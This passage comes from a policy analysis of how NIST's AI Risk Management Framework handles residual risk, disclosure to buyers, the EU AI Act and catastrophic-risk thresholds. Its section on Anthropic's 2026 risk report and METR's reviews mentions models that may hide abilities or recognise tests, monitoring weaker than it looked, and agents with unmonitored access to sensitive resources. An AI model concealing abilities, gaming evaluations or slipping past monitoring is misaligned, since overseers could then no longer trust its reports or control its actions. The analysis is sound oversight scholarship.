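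If the scan supplier used this procedure, its chief medical officer might act as the authorizing official. The officer would see both the average of 18 harms a year and the 10% chance of a year with 72, and could refuse to release the model until the supplier could test scanner updates. The approval might then last a year and cover only scanners the supplier had tested. If managers thought the 10% was too high, they could attach their own estimate but not replace the assessors' figure.

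The AI RMF has no equivalent requirement, and the signed risk acceptance that M-25-21 requires of federal agencies does not apply to private companies.

SP 800-37 also treats lesser risks more carefully than MANAGE 1.3 does. It explains that prioritizing some risks does not necessarily mean ignoring the others, since an organization may devote fewer resources to them or address them later.

Risk can still be high when there is a named official, because NIST again leaves the acceptable amount to the organization's own tolerance, and the official has to balance security and privacy against the organization's mission. The official must consider risks to individuals, other organizations and the country, but everyone NIST lists as a recipient of the finished package holds a post inside the organization.

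## What buyers and users are told about residual risk

In MANAGE 1.4, NIST asks organizations to document residual risks to "both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", but not to share that record with them. The supplier of the scan model could therefore do what MANAGE 1.4 describes by documenting every risk to the hospitals that buy the model and the radiologists who use it, without showing the record to either group.

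NIST writes in the *Framing Risk* chapter that documenting residual risks "will inform end users about potential negative impacts of interacting with the system". But the documentation can inform end users only if someone gives it to them, and MANAGE 1.4 does not include that step.

### From documenting to disclosing

The missing step is in the Playbook, where NIST suggests that organizations set up procedures for disclosing residual risks to the relevant downstream actors, and tell them about requirements for safe operation, known limitations and suggested warning labels. For the scan model, a requirement for safe operation would be that a second reader checks every image the model doesn't flag. A known limitation would be that the supplier never tested the model on children. A warning label on the radiologist's screen might read, "An unflagged scan may still contain an urgent finding."

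The Playbook entry also includes questions about how the organization will communicate revisions, and how accessible and current its information is for people outside.

Because the Playbook is voluntary, a company can follow its advice on record-keeping and skip its advice on disclosure. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, sorts the Playbook's suggestions for the Manage function by kind of work. It puts documenting residual risks under maintaining documentation, and disclosing them under communicating with stakeholders. In many companies, different departments would do these two jobs.

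Two other subcategories in the Core come closer to calling for disclosure. Under GOVERN 4.2, teams document the risks and potential impacts of their AI technology and "communicate about the impacts more broadly", though NIST doesn't specify to whom. Under MAP 2.2, they document the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. This documentation should contain enough information to help "relevant AI actors" make decisions, which implies that those actors can read it. A hospital could reasonably cite MAP 2.2 when asking its supplier for details, but the supplier could refuse without breaking any rule.

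None of these subcategories specifies a format. One supplier could send a table of error rates and another a paragraph stating that "performance may vary", so a hospital choosing between them would have little to compare.

People who are affected by a system but don't use it are told even less. A patient whose scan waits in the queue and a customer whose account the bank's system freezes are neither acquirers nor end users. NIST recognizes in *Framing Risk* that residual risk affects such people directly, but MANAGE 1.4 does not mention them. Under MANAGE 4.3, organizations do communicate incidents and errors to affected communities, so the patient might hear about a missed finding after it happened, but not about the chance of one beforehand.

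### Why a supplier's figure may not fit a buyer

Suppose the supplier discloses its residual risk as about 12 serious harms from ordinary misses in every 100,000 scans. A hospital that runs 10,000 scans a year can expect about 1.2 such harms a year only if it resembles the average hospital in the supplier's estimate.

If 6% of a trauma hospital's scans contain an urgent finding instead of 2%, the model has three times as many chances to miss one. The hospital may also have no second reader at night, when it takes half its scans.

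| For 10,000 scans a year | Average hospital | Trauma hospital | Trauma hospital with no second reader at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent findings | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Findings the model misses (5%) | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Misses that remain after any second reading | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Expected serious harms (30%) | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

The same model, with the same error rate, causes more than five times as much harm in the last column as in the first. The trauma hospital might still want it, because at the old rate of 3% it could expect 18 of its 600 urgent patients to suffer serious harm in the queue. But if it knew what the supplier had assumed, it could hire a night reader and avoid another 2.7 harms a year.

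The risk of drift is spread even less evenly. If only a quarter of hospitals use the scanners whose software update makes the model less accurate, those hospitals bear all the additional harm in a bad year. An average across all customers would overstate the risk for most of them and badly understate it for the rest.

The supplier may also measure something other than what the buyer cares about, a problem NIST raises in its discussion of third-party systems. Suppose a developer tells the bank that its fraud model correctly classifies 99% of honest payments and 99% of fraudulent ones. Out of a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, the model would catch 990 frauds and freeze 9,990 honest payments. About ten of every eleven freezes would be mistakes. The developer's figure is accurate, but the bank also needs to know how many customers it will wrongly cut off.

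A buyer needs the parts of the supplier's residual risk calculation more than the total: the error rates under different conditions, the use the supplier assumed, the safeguards it counted on, and who has to operate them. The buyer also needs to know which risks the supplier couldn't estimate and when the model changes. It can then replace the supplier's assumptions with its own and compare the result with its risk tolerance.

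According to Winters and Fergusson, the Playbook also suggests that buyers stop using third-party systems that exceed their own risk tolerance, and treat sparse documentation as a possible sign of risk. A hospital that got only the "performance may vary" paragraph could reasonably choose another supplier, if there is one.

NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the profile would help operators communicate their requirements for trustworthy AI to developers and others in the supply chain. One example in the note is a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components, to give reasons that an auditor can trace. A large electricity company could write such requirements into a contract, but a small clinic would have much less bargaining power, so it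 depends more on what suppliers disclose to everyone.

### Reasons to withhold detail

Suppliers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. If a bank explained exactly which payments trigger a freeze, criminals would send other kinds. For the most capable models, a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help someone else do it.

Developers may also withhold information about risk to protect trade secrets. In a 2026 risk report that covered its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, removed text that it expected to increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree the public benefit did not justify. It planned to show the removed text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

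Fear of lawsuits may matter as much, though companies have less reason to admit it. The scan supplier wrote in its record that it expects 14.4 serious harms a year, and an injured patient's lawyer would want to show that to a jury. But keeping the record private is a poor defense. A court can usually order a company to hand over relevant documents, and under US product liability law a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn people of a danger it knew about.

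These reasons justify withholding particular details more often than withholding the risk itself. The scan supplier could tell hospitals:

> We expect about 14 serious harms in 100,000 scans a year. This assumes that 2% of scans contain an urgent finding and that a second reader checks every unflagged scan. In about one year in 25, a scanner update could raise the total to around 72. We do not know whether radiologists who use the model become worse at finding urgent cases themselves.

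The supplier could give error rates for each type of scanner to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. These rates would be very useful to a hospital but wouldn't let a competitor copy the model. A hospital could also test the model on its own old scans, which fits the Playbook's suggestion to test third-party systems in ways that don't expose proprietary algorithms.

Readers of a summary can't tell whether the missing material would change their minds. An independent reviewer who has seen the full version can help. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI systems, now begins its reviews with a statement about redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.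 Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer rely solely on the company that removed the text.

### Duties to inform under the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty by requiring providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions for use. It will apply on the same postponed dates as the Act's other high-risk rules. The table compares Article 13 with NIST's voluntary material, using a hospital as the example buyer.

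| What the hospital needs | NIST | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limitations | Documented under MAP 2.2; disclosure suggested in the Playbook | Required |
| Error rates and how the supplier measured them | Documented under MEASURE 2.3 | Required, as levels of accuracy and the metrics used |
| Performance for particular groups of patients | No specific disclosure to buyers | Required where appropriate |
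| Safeguards the hospital must operate | Disclosure suggested in the Playbook | Required, including measures for human oversight |
| The total residual risk | Documented under MANAGE 1.4; disclosure suggested in the Playbook | No total required, but the provider must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks |

The last row shows the main gap in Article 13. Under Article 9, the provider has to judge that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and it describes its risk management in technical documentation that authorities can demand. The deployer has no equivalent right to see that documentation. The hospital would learn the model's accuracy and the situations in which it may be dangerous, but would have to work out the overall residual risk itself. That information may be more useful to a trauma hospital than the supplier's assessment of the overall risk, because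 the assessment fits such a hospital badly.

Article 13 also requires disclosure only to deployers. Under other articles, a deployer must tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about them, and those people can ask for an explanation of some decisions with serious effects. Neither the notice nor the explanation has to include how often the system is wrong. The bank's customers would probably not be entitled to either, because the Act's high-risk entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

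Article 53, which already applies, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. The documentation should give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and let them meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the required minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and information about its training data. The list does not include test results or estimates of risk, although the EU's AI Office can get evaluation results for the most capable models.

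A vendor building a fraud tool might therefore receive a full description of the underlying model without learning how often its safeguards fail. The vendor can ask for more, and companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to answer requests for necessary further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Article 53 protects trade secrets and exempts most open-source models from the duty to inform vendors. The bank that buys the finished tool depends on what the vendor passes on.

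### What companies disclose

Developers disclose less than these rules might suggest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored large AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Some of that fall comes from changes in the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several existing ones. They also scored four of the 13 companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The two averages therefore come from different tests and different groups of companies.

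But some companies disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The researchers also cite a decline in Amazon's disclosure of how it labels versions of its models. This decline matters to buyers because a hospital that can't tell one version from the next doesn't know whether last year's test results still apply.

Companies' scores also vary widely around the average. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes three groups of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored 95, the highest the index has recorded. Its report included numerical results from a test of harmful outputs, where other companies might only have pointed to a technical paper. Such results are useful, but a bank would still have to find out for itself how often a system built on the model froze the wrong account.

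The index is an imperfect guide to residual risk. Its score combines risk mitigation with subjects such as training data and economic impact, and companies earn credit for disclosing a risk regardless of its size. The researchers also found that disclosures had become wordier, partly because most companies now prepare their own reports for the index.

The best evidence on smaller developers is slightly older. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A model card is a short document that describes a model's uses, performance and limits. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A buyer would need the last two to estimate risk.

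In 2025 NIST published an outline of a possible standard for documenting AI models and datasets, as part of a project in which it drafts early text for private standards bodies to develop. Such a standard might help by making two suppliers' documents easier to compare, but it would probably be voluntary too, and a document about a model can't cover the staffing and safeguards of the hospital that uses it.

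### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that a developer can disclose a lot about residual risk and still leave much that outsiders can't check. Its 186 pages cover three dangers: misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), AI that automates research, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. Some concern how likely a model is to be misaligned, and others whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it were. This is close to the usual calculation of residual risk, and it lets readers see where Anthropic is least sure. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from misalignment that is unknown and pervasive only "somewhat likely". In a separate section on limitations, it warns, among other things, that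 models might have stronger hidden abilities, and recognize tests more often, than it believes.

In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The report came out on August 14, so its readers learned of the gap about four months after it closed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discussed other incidents that Anthropic described, including one in which unrestricted AI agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

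A bank that builds on Claude would learn something from all this about how carefully Anthropic works, but very little about wrongly frozen accounts, because the report covers catastrophes, not everyday errors.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

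The reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating itself to anyone relying on the report. A risk that is low because safeguards work may stay low as models improve, but one that is low because the models are too weak could rise with the next release.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions had made this safeguard look better than it was. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, so the public got this correction about two months after the report.

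Anthropic withheld much more from a later assessment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a greater loss, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently.

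On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's February report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. A customer who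 read only Anthropic's report would have reached the conclusion METR came to accept, but on inadequate evidence.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works on such investigations at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, Cotra argues, so outsiders need the evidence behind them. Cotra also expects publication to let competitors copy safety methods that work, bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and expose reviewers who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies they assess.

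Cotra accepts that limited staff and the protection of intellectual property will always prevent full openness. She cites METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face as an example of what is possible. METR did not share its prompts or code, but Cotra believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Six weeks after she published the essay in September, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research were much less able to interpret its findings, because they could see the conclusions but not most of the key evidence.

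## The argument that thresholds are needed to constrain catastrophic risk

Disclosure can tell outsiders how much risk a developer has accepted, but it doesn't limit the amount. A limit matters most for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic, because nobody could compensate all the victims afterwards. The argument that NIST's framework cannot provide such a limit goes like this:

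1. Each organization chooses its own risk tolerance.
2. A system conforms to the framework if its residual risk stays within that tolerance.
3. A system with any level of risk can therefore conform, as long as the organization's tolerance is loose enough.
4. The people who choose the tolerance would bear only a small part of a catastrophic loss, so they have too little reason to make it strict.
5. To constrain catastrophic risk, someone other than the organization therefore has to set a threshold.

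This version of the argument is a reconstruction from several milder criticisms. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues come closest to it in *Affirmative safety* (2024), objecting that companies can ignore the framework and that NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable. They conclude that the framework "should not be a substitute for binding regulations", and they want developers to prove to a regulator that their risks are below limits the regulator has set. But they don't claim that a company could conform at any level of risk, and they credit NIST with giving the field a common language. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the narrower complaint that NIST recommends that companies define risk tolerances but gives them little guidance on how to define or use them.

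*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal that borrows from older safety-critical industries, defines risk tolerance differently, as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. On this definition, a level that a company chose to suit itself would not be a risk tolerance. Under the proposal, a developer setting a tolerance should consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where possible, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

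Step 2 simplifies the framework. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so "conforms" can only mean doing what the subcategories describe, and they describe much more than one comparison. The organization also documents harm to outsiders, brings in assessors who did not build the system, and decides whether the system achieves its purpose. But a reckless developer could do all of this, because none of it caps the risk. NIST's request for a "reasonable" tolerance might cap it if someone had the job of judging what is reasonable, but no one does.

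### Two developers with the same risk

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each estimate that their newest model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Documented tolerance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Estimate compared with tolerance | Ten times lower | 100 times higher |
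| Decision | Proceeds | Stops |

Both have followed their documented tolerance, so an auditor who checked only that would pass both.

The expected loss to society from Alder's model is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million a year. But Alder can lose at most the $10 billion it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 billion ÷ 10,000, or $1 million a year. Other people bear the remaining 99%. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A court can't collect more than a company has, so any damage beyond that amount costs the company nothing.

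The gap also affects which safeguards are worth buying. If a safeguard cost $20 million a year and halved the chance of catastrophe, it would save society $50 million a year and Alder $500,000. A company that looked only at its own losses would turn it down.

Executives consider more than their company's losses. They and their families would have to live through the catastrophe too, and some would refuse to take the risk on moral grounds. Nothing in the example forced Birch to choose a strict tolerance. So the fourth step describes a weak incentive, and some companies will be more cautious than their incentives require.

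Competition makes it harder for them to keep doing so. If Birch's customers move to Alder, Birch loses revenue and the public still faces Alder's 1 in 10,000 risk. Birch might then compare its model with Alder's and reason that releasing its own would add little to the existing danger. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that many developers now assess this "marginal" risk, each against a baseline of its own choosing. Total risk could then climb without any single release appearing to add much.

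The total also depends on the number of developers. If ten developers each operated at Alder's limit of 1 in 1,000, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% a year and 26% over 30 years (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). The UC Berkeley researchers listed this kind of "accrued risk" in their September 2022 letter to NIST, describing events that are unlikely in the short term but fairly likely over a longer period. An organization that compares only its own yearly risk with its own tolerance will not account for this accrued risk.

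The example shows only that opposite decisions about the same danger can both follow the framework's procedure. It does not prove that Alder is wrong to proceed. If its model brought the public $500 million of benefits a year, a government that weighed expected costs and benefits might let it go ahead, although many people would want a larger margin against a disaster of this size.

### The sentence about stopping

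One sentence in *Framing Risk* seems to contradict the claim that any level of risk can conform to the framework. NIST writes that when an AI system "presents unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can sufficiently manage the risks. Its examples are imminent significant negative impacts, severe harms that are occurring, and the presence of "catastrophic risks".

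On a plain reading, this restricts an organization's choice of tolerance. NIST gives catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable level, so a developer can't consistently state that its model presents such a risk and that the risk is acceptable. Alder has documented a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so it would have to stop unless it could argue that the risk is not "present".

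NIST doesn't define "present", and the word has at least three plausible meanings:

- **Any chance above zero.** Alder would have to stop, but so would a developer whose estimate was one in a billion. This fits badly with NIST's warning, in the same passage, that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.
- **More than a negligible chance.** This is more sensible, but someone has to decide what is negligible. Alder could say that 1 in 10,000 is.
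- **A danger that exists now.** A model that can already help someone make a biological weapon would qualify, while a future version that might be able to would not. This fits best with the neighboring words "imminent" and "actually occurring", but it leaves open how likely the harm has to be.

"Catastrophic" is also undefined. The UC Berkeley letter draws its description of "severe or catastrophic" effects from SP 800-30, NIST's older guide to cybersecurity risk assessment. Those effects include loss of life and major financial loss, so a single death might count, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries.

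The example of severe harms "actually occurring" shows why nobody can apply NIST's sentence mechanically. The hospital scan model from earlier sections fits that description because it causes about 14 serious harms a year. If the sentence were taken literally, the supplier would have to withdraw the model, and hospitals would go back to about 60 serious harms a year. NIST surely did not intend that. But a reader who allows for benefits and alternatives has to judge whether the risk is worth taking, which a risk tolerance was supposed to settle.

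The condition for starting again has a similar problem. In the August 2022 draft, the risks had to be "sufficiently mitigated", but in version 1.0 they have to be "sufficiently managed". Under MANAGE 1.3, managing a risk can also mean transferring or accepting it. Alder might argue that it had managed the risk once its board had discussed it, accepted it and signed the record.

That argument is weak, because the sentence applies only to risks that are already unacceptable, and accepting such a risk would make the instruction pointless. A better interpretation is that the organization has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But under the framework, the organization's own tolerance determines what is acceptable, so the sentence doesn't restrict that tolerance as it was supposed to.

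Between the two versions, NIST also cut "some" from the sentence's phrase "in some cases", which made the instruction firmer, and replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels". An outsider could try to compare risks to find the highest, but whether a risk is unacceptable depends on who is accepting it.

NIST doesn't name anyone to decide whether the conditions apply. The framework elsewhere makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, so at Alder the decision would fall to the people who chose the tolerance of 1 in 1,000. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with the principle in the sentence but would change who applies it. They want a regulator to review technical evidence and evidence on matters such as a company's safety culture and security, then decide whether the company is managing its risks well enough.

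The sentence therefore refutes, at least on paper, the claim that any level of risk can conform to the framework. A developer that admitted that a catastrophe was imminent and carried on would clearly depart from the framework. But the sentence has little effect on a developer in Alder's position, which can decide for itself that its risk is too remote to count as present.

### Why the sentence is not in the Core

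None of the Core's 72 subcategories contains the instruction to stop, so a company that worked through the Core in a spreadsheet, as many do with frameworks like this, could finish without reading it.

Two subcategories come close to setting a threshold. MANAGE 1.1 calls for an organization to determine whether development or deployment should proceed, but NIST gives no condition under which it must not. MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". That wording may not cover a model that gives a terrorist accurate help with biology, because the model might be performing as designed, and the developer could discover the danger in testing, before there were any outcomes.

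NIST does not explain the omission. The format of the Core is not much of an obstacle, since NIST could have written an outcome such as "Development and deployment stop where catastrophic risks are present." The history of the drafts suggests that the reason was practical. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, a 2022 paper by four of the UC Berkeley researchers, reported that NIST was open to covering catastrophic risks but found them challenging. NIST had to turn high-level principles into guidance that developers could act on, and it had limited resources for the work.

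GovAI, a research nonprofit based in Oxford, noticed that the March 2022 draft left out a passage on catastrophic risks from NIST's concept paper. It asked NIST to give more weight to unlikely but very harmful events, especially catastrophes that affect society. The next draft included the sentence about stopping in its section on risk tolerance. In version 1.0, NIST moved it to the section on prioritizing risks, next to advice on which systems deserve the most attention. A reader who looked up risk tolerance would no longer see that sentence as a limit on the organization's choice.

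*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) addresses much of this. The profile, from UC Berkeley, adapts the framework for developers of the most capable models. Under MAP 1.5, it advises them to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and it quotes NIST's sentence as an example. Setting these thresholds is one of its minimum expectations, which developers are to check before each major decision to develop or deploy a model. A developer using the profile would therefore come across NIST's sentence while setting its risk tolerance, but would still decide for itself what the sentence meant.

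NIST could make the same change in its own text during the current revision. The White House's instructions give it no reason to drop or strengthen the sentence.

### What the UC Berkeley researchers accepted in 2022

People who worry about catastrophic risk have not always wanted NIST to set a tolerance. In the UC Berkeley letter of September 2022, Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman, Mark Nitzberg, Brandie Nonnecke and Dan Hendrycks, who is known for research on AI catastrophes, agreed with NIST's statement that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". They explained that the specifics would depend on context, including regulation.

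They also urged NIST to keep the sentence about stopping. They saw broad agreement that organizations should give priority to the highest risks, including catastrophic ones. They pointed out that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework already refers readers, through two other NIST publications, to a scale that includes catastrophic effects on society, so NIST would not be doing anything new.

Daniel Eth, who commented on the same draft, singled out the same sentence as valuable. He supported its advice to avoid development and deployment when risks are high enough, and he agreed with counting potential catastrophes among those risks.

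Their position is an alternative to the argument for thresholds. An organization can choose its tolerance for ordinary risks, such as wrongly frozen bank accounts, while a general rule prohibits catastrophic ones. If the rule had a clear meaning, it would refute the claim that an organization can conform to the framework at any level of risk, and NIST would not have to set a numerical threshold.

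The letter is weaker evidence that the rule is enough. It advised an agency that had already decided against prescribing a tolerance, and asking the agency to keep a sentence was more likely to succeed than asking it to start again. Its five authors never wrote that the sentence alone would restrain a developer, and four of them, Barrett, Hendrycks, Newman and Nonnecke, later worked on the 2025 profile, which advises setting thresholds. Their acceptance of the rule also does not solve the incentive problem, because Alder would still be interpreting a rule whose violation would mostly hurt other people.

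### Whether a number would be false precision

The estimate that a developer compares with a precise limit, such as 1 in 100,000, may be little better than a guess. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical risk scores are easy to compare and add up, but can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They add that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over an AI system. Even *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which favors thresholds, acknowledges substantial uncertainty in risk estimates.

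Suppose Alder asked three experts for the yearly chance of catastrophe, and they answered 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The middle answer is within Alder's tolerance of 1 in 1,000. The average of the three is not:

(0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0034, or about 1 in 300.

If Alder used a simple average of the experts' estimates, it would have to stop. If Birch relied on the most optimistic expert, whose estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 just meets its tolerance, it could go ahead. When estimates are this far apart, the choice of expert can matter more than the choice of limit, so the developer would still have discretion even if a government set the limit.

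This is a good objection to relying on a precise probability, but it doesn't show that the organization should set the limit, because a tolerance Alder writes for itself depends on the same three experts. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of threshold. Eth asked NIST to put more emphasis on qualitative measurement where numbers are impractical, since readers might otherwise neglect risks that are hard to quantify. A rule can refer to something testers can observe, such as whether a model gives a novice working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, as most developers' own thresholds do.

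A rule can also set in advance what happens when nobody knows the risk. Under the framework, an organization documents the risks it cannot measure and may then proceed. Wasil and colleagues would require the developer to present evidence that the risk is below the limit, so three experts who disagreed by a factor of 10,000 would probably be a reason to refuse permission. This would be safer, but if no developer could provide convincing evidence, the rule would amount to a ban, and the public would lose the benefits of models that were in fact safe.

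### Voluntary guidance and legal limits

The framework is voluntary, so NIST could not have constrained developers simply by publishing a numerical threshold. If NIST added a strict one now, Alder could ignore it.

But a framework can fail to constrain a company either because it doesn't rule anything out, which thresholds address, or because nobody enforces it, which legal force addresses.

| | The organization sets the limit | An outside body sets the limit |
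|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Alder can choose 1 in 1,000 and follow the guidance | Alder can ignore the limit, but outsiders can see that it has |
| **Legally binding** | Alder has to keep to its limit, but can choose a loose one | Alder has to meet the limit or stop |

The AI RMF belongs in the top left. A published number would move it to the top right, a modest improvement. Alder's directors would have to explain to customers and journalists why their tolerance was, say, 100 times looser than the government's recommendation. A law that refers to NIST's guidance can take a limit from it only if the guidance contains one, so publishing a number would also let legislators adopt it later, as Texas has already adopted parts of the guidance.

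Another reply is that NIST should not choose these limits. Deciding how large a chance of mass death is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research is a political question, and NIST's expertise is in measurement. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, a regulator rather than the companies sets the limit, but that regulator has legal authority that NIST lacks.

This is a convincing defense of NIST, but anyone who makes it has accepted the argument's conclusion. If elected governments should set the limit, Alder's board should not, yet the board decides by default until a legislature acts. Legislatures can overlook people abroad, who never voted for them but could also be harmed by a catastrophe. They are still better placed than a company to speak for the people at risk. In 2022 the ACLU wanted to go further and make affected communities key decision-makers, whereas NIST's draft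 only had organizations consult them.

Companies could also voluntarily ask the public what level of risk is acceptable, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had done so. It also found no evidence that the developer had sought regulators' views on the question or justified departing from the norms of other industries, and it gave the developer a score of zero for how it had defined its risk tolerance.

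Some companies opposed uniform rules for a different reason. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, asked NIST in 2022 to add that "a one-size-fits-all approach is unlikely to be effective". Its main example was low-risk systems, for which measuring qualities such as reliability might not be worth the cost. This supports setting different limits for a film recommender and a hospital scan model, but it doesn't justify limits 1,000 times apart for Alder and Birch, whose models pose the same danger to the same people.

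### Records as evidence

The last reply is that a documented tolerance can constrain a company even if the company chose it. In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggested that courts or insurers might expect developers to show that they had used the framework reasonably as part of due care. *Actionable Guidance* cites similar advice that organizations can use their NIST Cybersecurity Framework profiles as evidence of due care.

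Alder's record would be awkward to defend because it shows that the company knew of a possible $1 trillion catastrophe and was prepared to accept ten times the risk it had estimated. A buyer who saw the record might choose Birch. Directors who expected a judge to read it might think harder before approving it. The reply therefore shows that a self-chosen tolerance can have some effect.

But it assumes that companies write such records. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reports that, by early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set the kind of tolerance it recommends. Developers' choice of safeguards implied a tolerance, but most outsiders could not work out what it was. The proposal therefore supports written tolerances, even without regulation. But the prospect of a lawsuit could also push companies toward vague phrases such as "low risk" that are harder to use against them. A record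 can also protect a careless company, because Alder could tell a court that it had followed the government's framework. This might help its case, though the court would not have to accept it as sufficient care.

Courts and insurers are also less useful for catastrophes than for smaller harms. After a $1 trillion disaster, a court could take everything Alder owned and cover only 1% of the loss. An insurer that covered Alder for $10 billion would expect to pay out an average of $1 million a year, so it could offer a discount of only about $500,000 for the $20 million safeguard. The insurer would have no better incentive than Alder to reduce the risk. The record would be most valuable to a regulator that read it before the model's release and could block that release.

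## Proposed thresholds and what AI developers have adopted

Anyone setting a threshold for an AI model first has to choose whether to limit the risk of harm, the model's abilities, or the risk the model adds to what people already face. Each kind of threshold requires different evidence, and a model can meet one kind but not another.

### Risk, capability and marginal thresholds

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer is about to release a model that knows a lot of biology. The developer's experts estimate that about 20 people a year seriously try to build a biological weapon that could kill 1,000 people. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI, 1 in 20,000 with the models already on the market, and 1 in 10,000 with the new model. The yearly chance of an attack is therefore about 0.02% without AI, 0.1% with existing models and 0.2% with the new one.

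| Threshold | Result for the new model | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack at most 0.15% | 0.2% | No |
| Novices using the model complete at most 50% of the steps in a laboratory test | 40% | Yes |
| At most 0.15 percentage points more risk than without AI | 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18 | No |
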